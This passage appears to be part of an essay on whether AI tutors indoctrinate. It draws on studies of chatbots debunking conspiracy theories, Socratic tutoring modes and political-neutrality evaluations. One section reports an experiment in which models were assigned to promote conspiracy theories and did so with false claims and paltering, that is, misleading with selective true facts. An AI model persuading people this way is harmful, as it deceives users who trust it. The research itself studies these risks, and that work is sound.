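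Mockery works for false claims too, so the pupil is right only because whoever set up the tutor happened to be right. She has learned nothing about planes or ice that would support her belief. If a classmate mocks her for trusting the government, she has no answer and may well switch back. Or she may refuse to listen to anyone who raises a concern about aircraft emissions, including a scientist with a real finding. Then the tutor has indoctrinated her on the outcome test as well. If she is still willing to listen, "bullying" is a better word for what the tutor did. In both cases the tutor has wronged her, though the harm is smaller than if it had bullied her into believing something false.

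An emergency might excuse pressuring someone to give up a false belief, but a tutor that sees the same pupil all year can hardly use that excuse. Pressure would be easier to excuse if giving reasons did not change people's minds. Many psychologists thought it did not in the case of conspiracy theories, because people seemed to adopt them to satisfy a need for control, certainty or a sense of being unique. On that view, presenting believers with facts is mostly a waste of time.

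### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, or about eight minutes. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and told it to "very effectively persuade" them against the theory. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI.

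In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Each fall was about 20% of people's starting level of belief. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

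Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory dropped below the midpoint of the scale. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, doubts that the results overturn the older explanations. He compares conspiracy theories to junk food, which leaves people hungry, and thinks the longings that attracted people to the theories remain.

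In June 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the published analysis did not consistently apply the paper's screening rules and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20% and present after two months. In the Retraction Watch article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. These replications are reassuring, especially since the original researchers or their collaborators ran most of the follow-up studies.

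These results undermine the excuse for pressuring people, because a short conversation full of accurate facts can shift the views of even committed believers. They are less useful for the outcome test. A change that lasts two months might last because the person understood the evidence, or because she has stopped listening to the other side.

### Facts, rapport and the messenger

The AI in the 2024 study was also polite and attentive, and some participants may have seen it as an authority. Later experiments tried to find out how much these factors contributed to the result.

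*Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, summarise the finding as evidence that the factual content was mainly responsible. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether the messenger had to be an AI. Its 955 participants discussed either a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, and the effect persisted when they thought they were talking to a human expert. So people were not simply deferring to a machine. But an expert is also an authority, so the experiment does not show that the facts would have worked without an authority presenting them.

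Rabb and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to separating the effect of reasons from the effect of pressure. They recruited 1,224 US adults who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. Another talked to the same model about working from home. A third read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, but was given no arguments against it.

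The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home and by 9.3 points more than the warning, so the warning alone achieved less than a third of the effect. This is the closest thing to a test of the mocking tutor, and it suggests that disapproval without reasons persuades poorly. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because reading a warning takes a moment, while people in the conversation received several rounds of replies to what they had said. A single warning is also much milder than a year of ridicule.

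The effect faded more than in the 2024 study. Average belief in the debunking group was 82 before the conversation, 67 right after it and 70 about five weeks later. Belief in the control group had also fallen by then, so the researchers estimate that about half of the original effect remained. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, published the study, but the researchers had registered their main predictions in advance.

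The evidence on other subjects is more mixed. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion on claims, such as that social media make people stupid, after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion. The others shifted early and then moved partway back, and the messages they had received tended to be more emotional. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both among 32 people and in 750 conversations from an earlier study. These are correlations, and some of the samples are small, but they are a reason not to conclude that facts alone explain the persuasion.

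### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

If facts persuade people because they are facts, an AI should be less persuasive when it argues for a false theory than when it argues against one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. A fact-checking system later classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

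The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale and how many of the AI's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | AI argues against | AI argues for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
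| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. People in the first experiment also thought the AI's arguments were better when it promoted the conspiracy, and they did not find it any more biased. On average, their beliefs afterward depended more on the AI's instructions than on the truth.

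The people who gave up a conspiracy theory may still have had reasons for doing so. A juror who convicts someone because of a forged letter has reasoned from the evidence, just like a juror who relies on a genuine one. But neither can tell whether the letter is genuine just by reading it, so they depend on others to keep forgeries out of court. People talking to an AI are in a similar position. Even when GPT-4o without safeguards argued *against* conspiracy theories, 11.8% of its claims were false, so some people probably reached a true belief partly through bad evidence.

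Telling the AI to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about three-fifths, and did not significantly change the effect of arguing against one. In 15% of the conversations in which the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it did not do so, and often ended up arguing against it. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even without being told to be accurate, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can therefore build systems whose influence tends towards the truth, but not all of them had done so.

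Accurate claims can still mislead. When GPT-4o followed the instruction to promote a theory truthfully, it kept 64% of its usual effect. It chose suggestive facts and left out their context, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call *paltering*. A school that checked a tutor's statements one at a time would miss this, because each statement would be true.

In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. The share who said they would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but no model raised that share by more than 9 points when arguing for it.

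The researchers then revealed the deception to everyone the AI had misled, and had the AI rebut its own false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. On the outcome test this is encouraging, since closed-minded people would have ignored the correction. But one participant who was unsure whether the government sprays chemtrails went from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then down to 10 after the correction. Someone who swings that far may be responding to evidence or agreeing with whoever spoke last. It is hard to tell which, because the correction came immediately and with an admission that the AI had lied.

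### Reasonable trust in a correction

The pupil who asks about chemtrails cannot sample the air at that altitude herself, so she has to take somebody's word for what is in it. Doing so is not closed-minded. Patients do the same with doctors, and a patient who insisted on checking everything would seldom get treated. The pupil's trust is reasonable if she has some grounds for thinking the source reliable and would trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

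The experiments suggest that people often trust AI indiscriminately. In the 2026 studies, those who trusted AI more shifted their views further in whichever direction it argued. The AI therefore has to give users a way to notice when their trust is misplaced.

The tutor should start by citing sources that are real, that the user can open, and that do not simply lead back to another AI. It should also say how sure it is. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT judged more than 700 scientific claims and got about 80% right. Since guessing would get half of them right, the researchers scored this as only 60% better than chance. When they asked the same question ten times, ChatGPT sometimes answered "true" five times and "false" five times. A user who asked once would have seen a confident answer and no sign that the next one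 might contradict it. Newer models may well be more consistent, but a developer can measure their consistency and have the tutor admit when it cannot give a reliable answer.

Admitting ignorance matters most when little is known yet, and it need not make a correction useless. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) covers theories about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, studied while the events were still recent. According to New Atlas, the chatbot could weaken these beliefs even though it acknowledged when there was too little information to draw a conclusion, and it encouraged people to consult credible sources.

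A tutor should also disclose any instruction to change the user's mind, so that the user can allow for it. Rabb and colleagues recommend being open about a debunking chatbot's goals and prompt, partly because believers might otherwise see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy. However, people may object to open persuasion. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the US and UK to judge descriptions of campaign contacts. People found openly persuasive contact less acceptable, and more threatening to their freedom, than contact meant to inform them. They also judged AI more harshly than human campaigners. A company that wants people to use its chatbot may therefore prefer not to disclose the chatbot's aims, but then users will trust it for the wrong reasons.

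A tutor that cites genuine sources and states its purpose honestly can still palter, or mislead with true statements, by picking ten good sources that all support the same side. The tutor should also bring up facts that seem to support the other side. For example, governments have seeded clouds to make rain. A pupil who learns this from her tutor, along with how cloud seeding differs from what the chemtrail theory claims, has less reason to feel deceived when she sees it in a chemtrail video.

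## Tutors that ask questions instead of giving answers

A tutor that corrects a pupil's beliefs has to make claims, and the pupil usually has to take some of them on trust. A tutor that only asks questions seems to avoid this problem, since any conclusion the pupil reaches will be her own. Several developers offer a *Socratic mode*, in which the AI asks questions and gives hints before answering, or instead of answering. It is named after Socrates, the Athenian philosopher who questioned people about things they thought they understood, such as courage.

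### What the instructions tell the model to do

By September 2025, three of the best-known assistants had a mode of this kind: study mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT, learning mode in Anthropic's Claude and guided learning in Google's Gemini. Students chose these modes and could leave them. In ChatGPT, they could switch study mode off mid-conversation. Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, is a separate tutor designed to guide pupils towards answers instead of giving them. OpenAI built study mode by adding instructions to its ordinary model. Companies can rewrite such instructions quickly, so details from 2025 are a poor guide to what these products do a year later.

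The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for teaching, on a maths platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use. The system prompt told LearnLM to write a short Socratic reply that would help the pupil find the mistake without revealing the answer. The prompt also included the question, the pupil's wrong answer and the misconception behind it.

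Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, describe MAIKE, a tutor for students writing argumentative essays. MAIKE first checks a student's draft for weak claims and gaps in the reasoning. It then writes eight possible questions about them, and a separate step picks one. In "Think" mode, it asks the student what she means, what she is assuming or how she knows. In "Write" mode, it helps her plan a revision. Each reply can contain at most one question, and no answers, sample arguments or sentences for the essay. A student who is stuck can press a button for a simpler version of the question.

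Socratic Mind, a tool described in Times Higher Education's *When AI asks why and facilitates critical thinking*, relies more on the teacher. Instructors give it possible answers, common misconceptions and marking criteria. Its follow-up questions nudge students towards more accurate reasoning "within the instructor's intended framework".

LearnLM and Socratic Mind therefore have a rough target for what the student should conclude, while MAIKE has only general standards for a good argument. This difference matters a great deal for indoctrination, but students may not notice it because all three tutors ask questions.

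Whether a pupil can switch the questions off also matters. In maths, a school has good reason to want a mode that pupils can't switch off, because many of them would rather have the answer. On a contested issue, being able to switch it off protects the pupil. She can ask the ordinary assistant for the main arguments on each side and notice what the tutor's questions left out, unless the assistant has the same slant.

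### The case for questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that AI should help people think by raising questions. He expects people to need AI's help with more and more decisions, and he worries that it will steer them by *nudging*, or presenting choices so that people tend to pick a particular one. For instance, an employer nudges its staff by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out. When everyone sees the same health warning on sugary drinks, people can argue about whether it should be there, but they have no shared experience to argue about if an AI nudges each of them differently.

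Koralus thinks a question can change someone's mind and still leave the new view their own. Suppose you believe that knowledge is a true belief for which you have good reasons. Someone then asks you whether a man knows the time if he looks at his watch at noon and it shows noon, but he doesn't realise the watch is broken. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most people conclude that he doesn't know the time, so they have to reconsider the definition. Your new view is your own whether the question came from Socrates, an AI or yourself, because you used your own judgement to answer it.

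Such questioning aims at what Koralus calls *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for asking. Your judgement is in equilibrium if you would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. Scientists, for example, can leave out the question of whether an evil demon is deceiving them. You don't have to go through every question in the range, since there are too many, but you do have to respond to those that come up. A judgement in equilibrium is similar to an evidence-responsive belief. An indoctrinated person's belief may also survive any number of questions, but only because she has learned to dismiss them.

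Koralus wants AI to act like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student knows the main views on a subject and has faced the central questions about her own view. A beginner may not know what the tutor thinks. The student may end up disagreeing with the tutor even when both are in equilibrium.

Some evidence suggests that questions help people reason better. Favero and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI framed its feedback as questions than when it gave explanations.

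A tutor can also teach children to ask good questions. In one design for primary schools, the tutor first leads an inquiry, asking what a colour is and how the world would look without colours. Then they swap roles, and the child asks the questions while the tutor keeps her on the subject and encourages her to ask deeper ones. This is promising on the outcome test, because a child who has learned to ask people how they know something can ask the tutor the same question.

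### Socrates and the slave boy

Koralus acknowledges that questions can also do harm. He imagines ordering dinner in a hurry from a delivery app. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables, and he would choose the same after more thought. But the app asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area today, and he orders something else for fear of missing out. The question has made his choice worse by his own standards. Koralus says that the sophist, who taught persuasion in Socrates's Athens, "can superficially resemble the philosopher".

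People have made the same complaint about Socrates. In Plato's *Meno*, he asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how to draw a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy suggests doubling the sides, and Socrates's questions show him that this would make the area four times as large. The boy then suggests sides of three feet, which is also wrong. Socrates draws the diagonal and asks about the square built on it, and the boy agrees that this square has the right area. Socrates claims that he taught the boy nothing and that the boy recollected something his soul already knew. Critics reply that Socrates knew the answer, drew the crucial line himself and asked many questions that needed only a "yes".

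In geometry this does little harm, because the boy can count the triangles in the drawing and see for himself that Socrates is right. A pupil who learns fractions from LearnLM can check the result in a similar way. Nobody can check the answer to a contested question this way, and the "misconception" an instructor enters into the system may be a reasonable opinion that the instructor does not share. The LearnLM Team attribute some of their tutor's success to maths questions having precise answers, and say that their trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature.

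Leading questions can also hide a tutor's views more than a lecture does. A pupil who hears a teacher argue against eating meat knows what the teacher thinks and can allow for it. But a tutor instructed never to give answers may respond to "What do you think?" with another question. The rule is meant to protect the pupil's independence, but here it keeps her from learning the tutor's view, which she needs to know to judge its questions.

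Koralus's philosophy tutor has a milder version of this problem. He says the tutor's view will guide which questions she explores, and that she will at least raise the ones she thinks can be answered best from her view. A student could answer all of them honestly and never hear the question that is hardest to answer from the tutor's view.

Koralus proposes that communities of people seeking the truth, rather than one tutor or company, develop the sets of questions. Users would choose which communities to join, and the sets would compete in a marketplace. This would limit any one company's influence, but it would do less to help someone who believes in chemtrails and joins a community whose questions never address what the trails are made of.

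Another remedy is to model the tutor on a psychotherapist, who asks questions to help clients find their own answers. That could work well when a pupil is trying to decide what she values. It suits the chemtrails pupil less well, since she needs to learn about ice, which she can't do by reflecting on her own feelings. Therapists can also ask leading questions.

### Two ways to ask about eating meat

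Suppose a 14-year-old asks an AI tutor whether it is wrong to eat meat. The tutor could ask either of these sets of questions, one question at a time.

| Open questions | Leading questions |
|---|---|
| What do you think at the moment, and what is your main reason? | Can animals feel pain? |
| What would have to be true for that to be a good reason? | Is it wrong to cause pain when you don't have to? |
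| What might a farmer say about it, and what might a vegetarian say? | Could you stay healthy without meat? |
| Which of their points is hardest for you to answer? | So what does that tell you about eating meat? |

The leading questions contain a serious argument that a class could learn a lot from examining. On the intention test, the questions are indoctrination if the author of the prompt wants pupils to believe that eating meat is wrong whatever they learn later, but not if a teacher wants pupils to practise finding the weak point in an argument. The open questions don't push the pupil towards either answer, so they give less reason to suspect that anyone wants to stop her from changing her mind.

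As with the campaign tutor, the method test depends on how the tutor responds when the pupil argues back. Suppose she answers the second leading question by saying that her uncle's hens live outdoors and seem perfectly happy. She has found a gap in the argument, which doesn't cover animals that hardly suffer. If the tutor ignores the gap, asks whether she would like to be a hen, and keeps asking questions until she gives the answer it needs, it is bypassing her judgement, even though it never makes a claim.

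The open questions do better on this test because they ask the pupil to judge the arguments. But she may not know enough to answer them well. A 14-year-old may have little idea what a farmer would say, and a tutor that can't give answers won't tell her. She might come up with one weak argument for each side and think she has heard the best of both. The open questions would work better if the tutor could also supply some facts and arguments, as Koralus's philosophy tutor does.

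On the outcome test, the leading questions may have made her harder to persuade, because she doesn't see a teacher whose influence she might question, or she may change her mind the first time someone mentions free-range hens. The open questions seem more likely to keep her listening, but she may still refuse to discuss the subject again because she has "already thought about it". If the developer has trained the tutor not to challenge users' views, it might ask her open questions all year without ever asking one she finds awkward.

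### What the trials measured

Four recent studies followed students who used tutors that ask questions. Two measured learning, one measured essay quality, and one recorded what students typed. None measured whether students became more or less open to changing a belief.

The LearnLM Team studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools for seven weeks in 2025. They randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints when they got a maths question wrong, and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. Within the tutoring group, the platform randomly assigned each session either to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it. The table shows how often pupils succeeded after getting help.

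| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning, because pupils had to solve a problem on a new topic without help. Pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those tutored by humans, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM really did better at 93.6%. Even if it did, the trial doesn't show that questions work better than answers, since the two kinds of tutoring may have differed in other ways.

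The human supervisors also made LearnLM less persistent. They sent 74.4% of its messages unchanged, but when they stepped in, they most often did so to adjust the pace so that pupils would not get exasperated. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer, were asked to explain it, and wanted to know "Can I go now?" LearnLM might have done worse without supervisors to notice this impatience.

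In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a tutor stops asking questions. They randomly assigned graduate students in a Swiss robotics course to one of two tutors for three programming sessions over six weeks. One tutor replied with open questions, while the other made students improve their requests before it answered. The analysis covers the 66 students who attended the last session.

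The Socratic group did worse on the programming task in the first session, and learned about as much as the other group in the first two sessions. In the third, its scores improved more from pre-test to post-test than the other group's. But it started that session about 0.5 standard deviations behind and finished about 0.2 ahead, so some of the improvement may just have been catching up.

Afterwards, 52 students used an unrestricted chatbot for a three-week project. Of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 used the chatbot mainly to understand the material, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the other tutor. The students had volunteered for this part, and the two groups hadn't differed in this way during the lab sessions, so the result needs repeating. It is still encouraging, because a habit of asking for explanations could help someone notice a bad explanation. But a student can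 ask an AI to explain a view many times without doubting it.

The students rated the Socratic tutor as less helpful for learning. If pupils feel the same way, many will probably switch off a Socratic mode when they can.

Favero and colleagues came closest to measuring openness. In a single session of about two hours, 65 students at Swiss secondary schools wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with either MAIKE or a general educational chatbot. Both chatbots used the same language model and had instructions not to supply answers or write the essay, so the study compares two ways of withholding answers. After the researchers excluded three students who barely engaged with the task, 12 of 30 MAIKE users improved their overall score, as did 13 of 32 students in the other group. MAIKE users devoted more of their messages to ideas (56% against 44%),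 but a statistical test of a similar measure was inconclusive after correction for multiple comparisons.

Two teachers marked the essays, partly on whether the student dealt fairly with opposing positions. The researchers dropped this criterion because the teachers agreed on it no more often than chance would predict. They kept a score for rebuttal, but a closed-minded student can be very good at rebutting objections. The researchers also cite a 2026 study by Namaziandost and Teng, in which English learners who used a Socratic agent improved more in critical thinking and in their beliefs about knowledge than those who used a generic chatbot or no AI. But someone can have sophisticated beliefs about knowledge and still refuse to reconsider a particular opinion.

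In *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor*, Hashmi and Rebello (2026) used a language model to sort 2,874 messages to the tutor from 240 Purdue University students into 357 categories. The students were mostly working on a problem about an ice skater who slides down a ramp and around a vertical loop. The second most common kind of message asked the tutor what to do next. Hashmi and Rebello find this striking because the tutor was designed to make students do the reasoning themselves. But these messages made up only 4.4% of the total, or about 9% with three related kinds of request included. Students more often wrote or solved equations.

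The 20 most common categories of student messages included essentially no critical engagement with the tutor's suggestions. Hashmi and Rebello warn that critical messages may be scattered among the rarer categories, and there may be little to dispute in a physics problem with one right answer. But if students are just as reluctant to challenge a tutor about politics or ethics, the tutor could lead them to a conclusion with little resistance.

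## Assistants that claim political neutrality

If students seldom challenge what an AI suggests, an AI with no political view to pass on may seem safest. Developers have adopted this aim. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the principle that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training for *even-handedness*, or treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality. Schools have long asked much the same of teachers, and philosophers of education disagree about when teachers should comply.

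### When a teacher may promote a view

*Directive teaching* aims to get pupils to accept a particular view, and *nondirective teaching* presents views without that aim. Hardly anyone wants a chemistry teacher to stay neutral about whether water contains hydrogen, or a state school teacher to recruit for a political party, so the dispute is about the cases in between.

Michael Hand's *epistemic criterion*, proposed in 2008, tells teachers to treat a question as open only if contrary answers are reasonable (Tillson 2017, *When to Teach for Belief*). If we know the answer, the teacher should teach it, whether the subject is science, religion or politics. The number of people who disagree doesn't matter. Some people deny that the Holocaust happened, but their denial is unreasonable, so a history teacher should teach that it happened.

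Rent control is a harder case because it involves both a factual question and a value judgment. Whether capping rents improves the supply and quality of affordable housing is a factual question, and the consensus among academic economists is that it doesn't. Whether a city should cap rents also depends on how much weight to give tenants who would otherwise have to move. Under Hand's criterion, if the evidence is decisive, a teacher could teach the economists' finding as settled and still leave the policy question open.

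Tillson finds two arguments for the criterion in Hand's work. One is that pupils who see their teacher refuse to endorse a well-supported claim will conclude that evidence doesn't settle what to believe. The other is that when the evidence is ambiguous, a teacher who gets a class to accept one answer must have used something besides reasons, and so has indoctrinated them. Hand makes an exception where pupils see the teacher as an authority on the matter.

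Neither argument is conclusive. Bryan Warnick and D. Spencer Smith reply to the first that a maths teacher can set a problem and keep the answer to herself without making anyone think it has no answer. Tillson replies to the second that evidence can be strong enough to make a belief rational without making it irrational to disagree. A teacher could set out such evidence honestly and persuade some of the class. That seems right, so promoting a view on an open question doesn't automatically fail the method test.

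Tillson still defends the criterion for *momentous propositions*, which are those where being wrong has serious consequences. He imagines a smoker with lung cancer who complains that nobody told him about the risk, and a doctor who replies that the smoker never asked. Staying neutral or silent about such a question would be a moral failing.

Hand's view has several other rivals. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy judge policy questions by a *politically authentic* criterion, which is whether the question is live in public life, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. Warnick and Smith recommend *soft-directive* teaching, in which the teacher openly endorses a position and asks pupils to consider why it might be wrong. Maughn Gregory distrusts all teaching that aims at belief and would direct only how pupils investigate. A behavioural criterion counts a question as open whenever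 people disagree about it, but Hand rejects this, as *What is a controversial issue?* (2012) notes.

| Position | When may a teacher promote a view? | A class asks about rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | When hardly anyone disagrees | She takes no side on the evidence or the policy |
| Epistemic | When contrary answers are unreasonable | She teaches the economists' finding if it is decisive, and leaves the policy open if reasonable people still differ |
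| Politically authentic | When the policy question is no longer live | She leaves the policy open while parties and voters contest it |
| Soft-directive | On any question, if she invites disagreement | She says what she would do, gives her reasons and asks for objections |
| Procedural | Never | She teaches the class how to compare the studies |
| Momentous propositions | When we know the answer and mistakes are costly | She teaches the finding if believing the opposite would do serious harm |

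In *Revisited* (2026), Hand surveys the objections of the intervening years and still defends his criterion. Its one clear advantage over the behavioural and political criteria is that people can't turn a settled fact into an open question just by disputing it loudly. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge what is reasonable.

### Whether teachers should say what they think

A teacher can disclose her opinion without promoting it. McAvoy (2017), in *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, distinguishes *sharing* a view, as one among many, from *advocating* it. In her study with Hess, 79% of 518 high school students thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions, but those who approved felt strongly that teachers should not push or preach. About half of the 35 teachers surveyed worried that sharing would influence students. Hess and McAvoy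 think lessons designed to move students towards a party violate the students' autonomy, but they leave disclosure to the teacher's judgement of her class and her aims. In an NPR interview summarised by Education Week (2015), McAvoy said that how well discussions went depended more on whether the teacher had created a "culture of fairness" than on whether students knew her view.

Teachers also reveal opinions by accident, which Hess and McAvoy call *political seepage*. McAvoy imagines an economics teacher who remarks in passing that every indicator improved under President Obama, and that anyone who says otherwise doesn't know what they're talking about. Some students would take this as fact and others as bias. She cites Nancy and Richard Niemi, who found that teachers who make such remarks typically don't remember them and believe they keep their views private.

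Seepage can be much slighter than that. Tillson mentions a nod, a sceptical eyebrow, or a "that's right" before the discussion moves on. An AI assistant could similarly describe one side's "concerns" and the other side's "fears" in every answer for a year. The assistant's own claim to be neutral would be no more informative than the economics teacher's, so a developer has to compare what it writes for each side.

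### How Anthropic trains and tests for even-handedness

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, stay accurate, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, Claude should present several perspectives. If asked, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms that people who hold them would recognise and support.

Anthropic pursues political even-handedness in Claude partly through the system prompt and partly through character training. It has published some of the traits it has rewarded since early 2024, written in Claude's voice. In one, Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In another, it discusses subjects such as abortion and gun control without offering its own opinion. Anthropic calls the process experimental and often revises the traits, so the published ones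 may be out of date. Businesses that build products on Claude may also configure it to reflect different values, so a school can't assume that a tutor built on Claude will be even-handed.

To test the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican policy. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three measures:

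- *Even-handedness*: whether both requests got equally helpful answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether an answer acknowledged the other side of the argument.
- *Refusals*: whether the model declined to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treats these four scores as about equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests, Opus 4.1 5% and Llama 4 9%.

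The comparison was not quite equal, because Claude had a system prompt telling it to behave in these ways, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic has found that such prompts can noticeably affect the scores. Sonnet 4.5 also graded its own responses, so Anthropic repeated some of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed only 85%.

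This agreement doesn't show that the grades are unbiased, because both models may have learned the same slant from similar training text. Anthropic's *political-neutrality-eval* also explains that, for the opposing-perspectives measure, the company adjusted the threshold for Claude's grades to match GPT-5's as closely as possible, which produced some of the agreement. In Anthropic's appendix on a sample of 250 prompts, the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Claude failed it. Graders therefore have to decide whether a vague answer is fair, and reasonable people might disagree about that.

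Anthropic acknowledges other limits. The prompts mostly concern current US politics, every topic counts equally however much people care about it, and the test examines only single replies to short requests.

### OpenAI's test and later results

OpenAI published its own evaluation in October 2025. The evaluation used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

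| Kind of bias | What the model does |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's viewpoint beyond disagreeing about facts |
| User escalation | Repeats and amplifies the user's slant |
| Personal political expression | Presents political opinions as its own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasises one side where several legitimate views exist |
| Political refusals | Declines a political question without good reason |

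The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than OpenAI's earlier models. All the models did well on neutral or mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Biased answers usually gave personal opinions, covered the issue one-sidedly or amplified the question's slant.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including recipes and computer code, show any sign of political bias. If one response in 100 were about politics, nearly one in 100 of those could show bias under the same estimate. The estimate still suggests that overt bias is uncommon, but we can infer little from it about how ChatGPT would answer a pupil's political questions over a year.

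Anthropic has continued to report on the subject in its *system cards*, the documents developers publish about their tests of a new model. According to the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, that model is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 introduces tests of election integrity that run over several turns of conversation, and Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline responses in them than Opus 4.8. Longer conversations are closer to how a pupil uses a tutor, but election integrity is a narrower subject than political balance.

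### Fair answers and closed minds

An assistant trained in this way does fairly well on the intention test, since its developer is trying not to fix anyone's views. It should also do well on the content test if it presents open questions as open. But all these evaluations examine only text. Nobody asked readers what they came to believe, or whether they would still listen to an objection, so the scores don't bear directly on the outcome test.

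Even-handedness, as Anthropic measures it, is also fairness between users rather than fairness to one user. If one pupil asks only for arguments for votes at 16 and her classmate asks only for arguments against, an assistant that writes each of them an excellent one-sided essay treats them equally, but neither pupil hears the other side. The opposing-perspectives measure is more useful here. Even the best model acknowledged the other side in fewer than half of its answers, though someone who asks for a persuasive essay doesn't always want a rebuttal. The flattering tutor that calls both pupils mature would also score well on even-handedness. OpenAI's measure of escalation would detect this, provided the grader recognised flattery as amplifying the pupil's slant.

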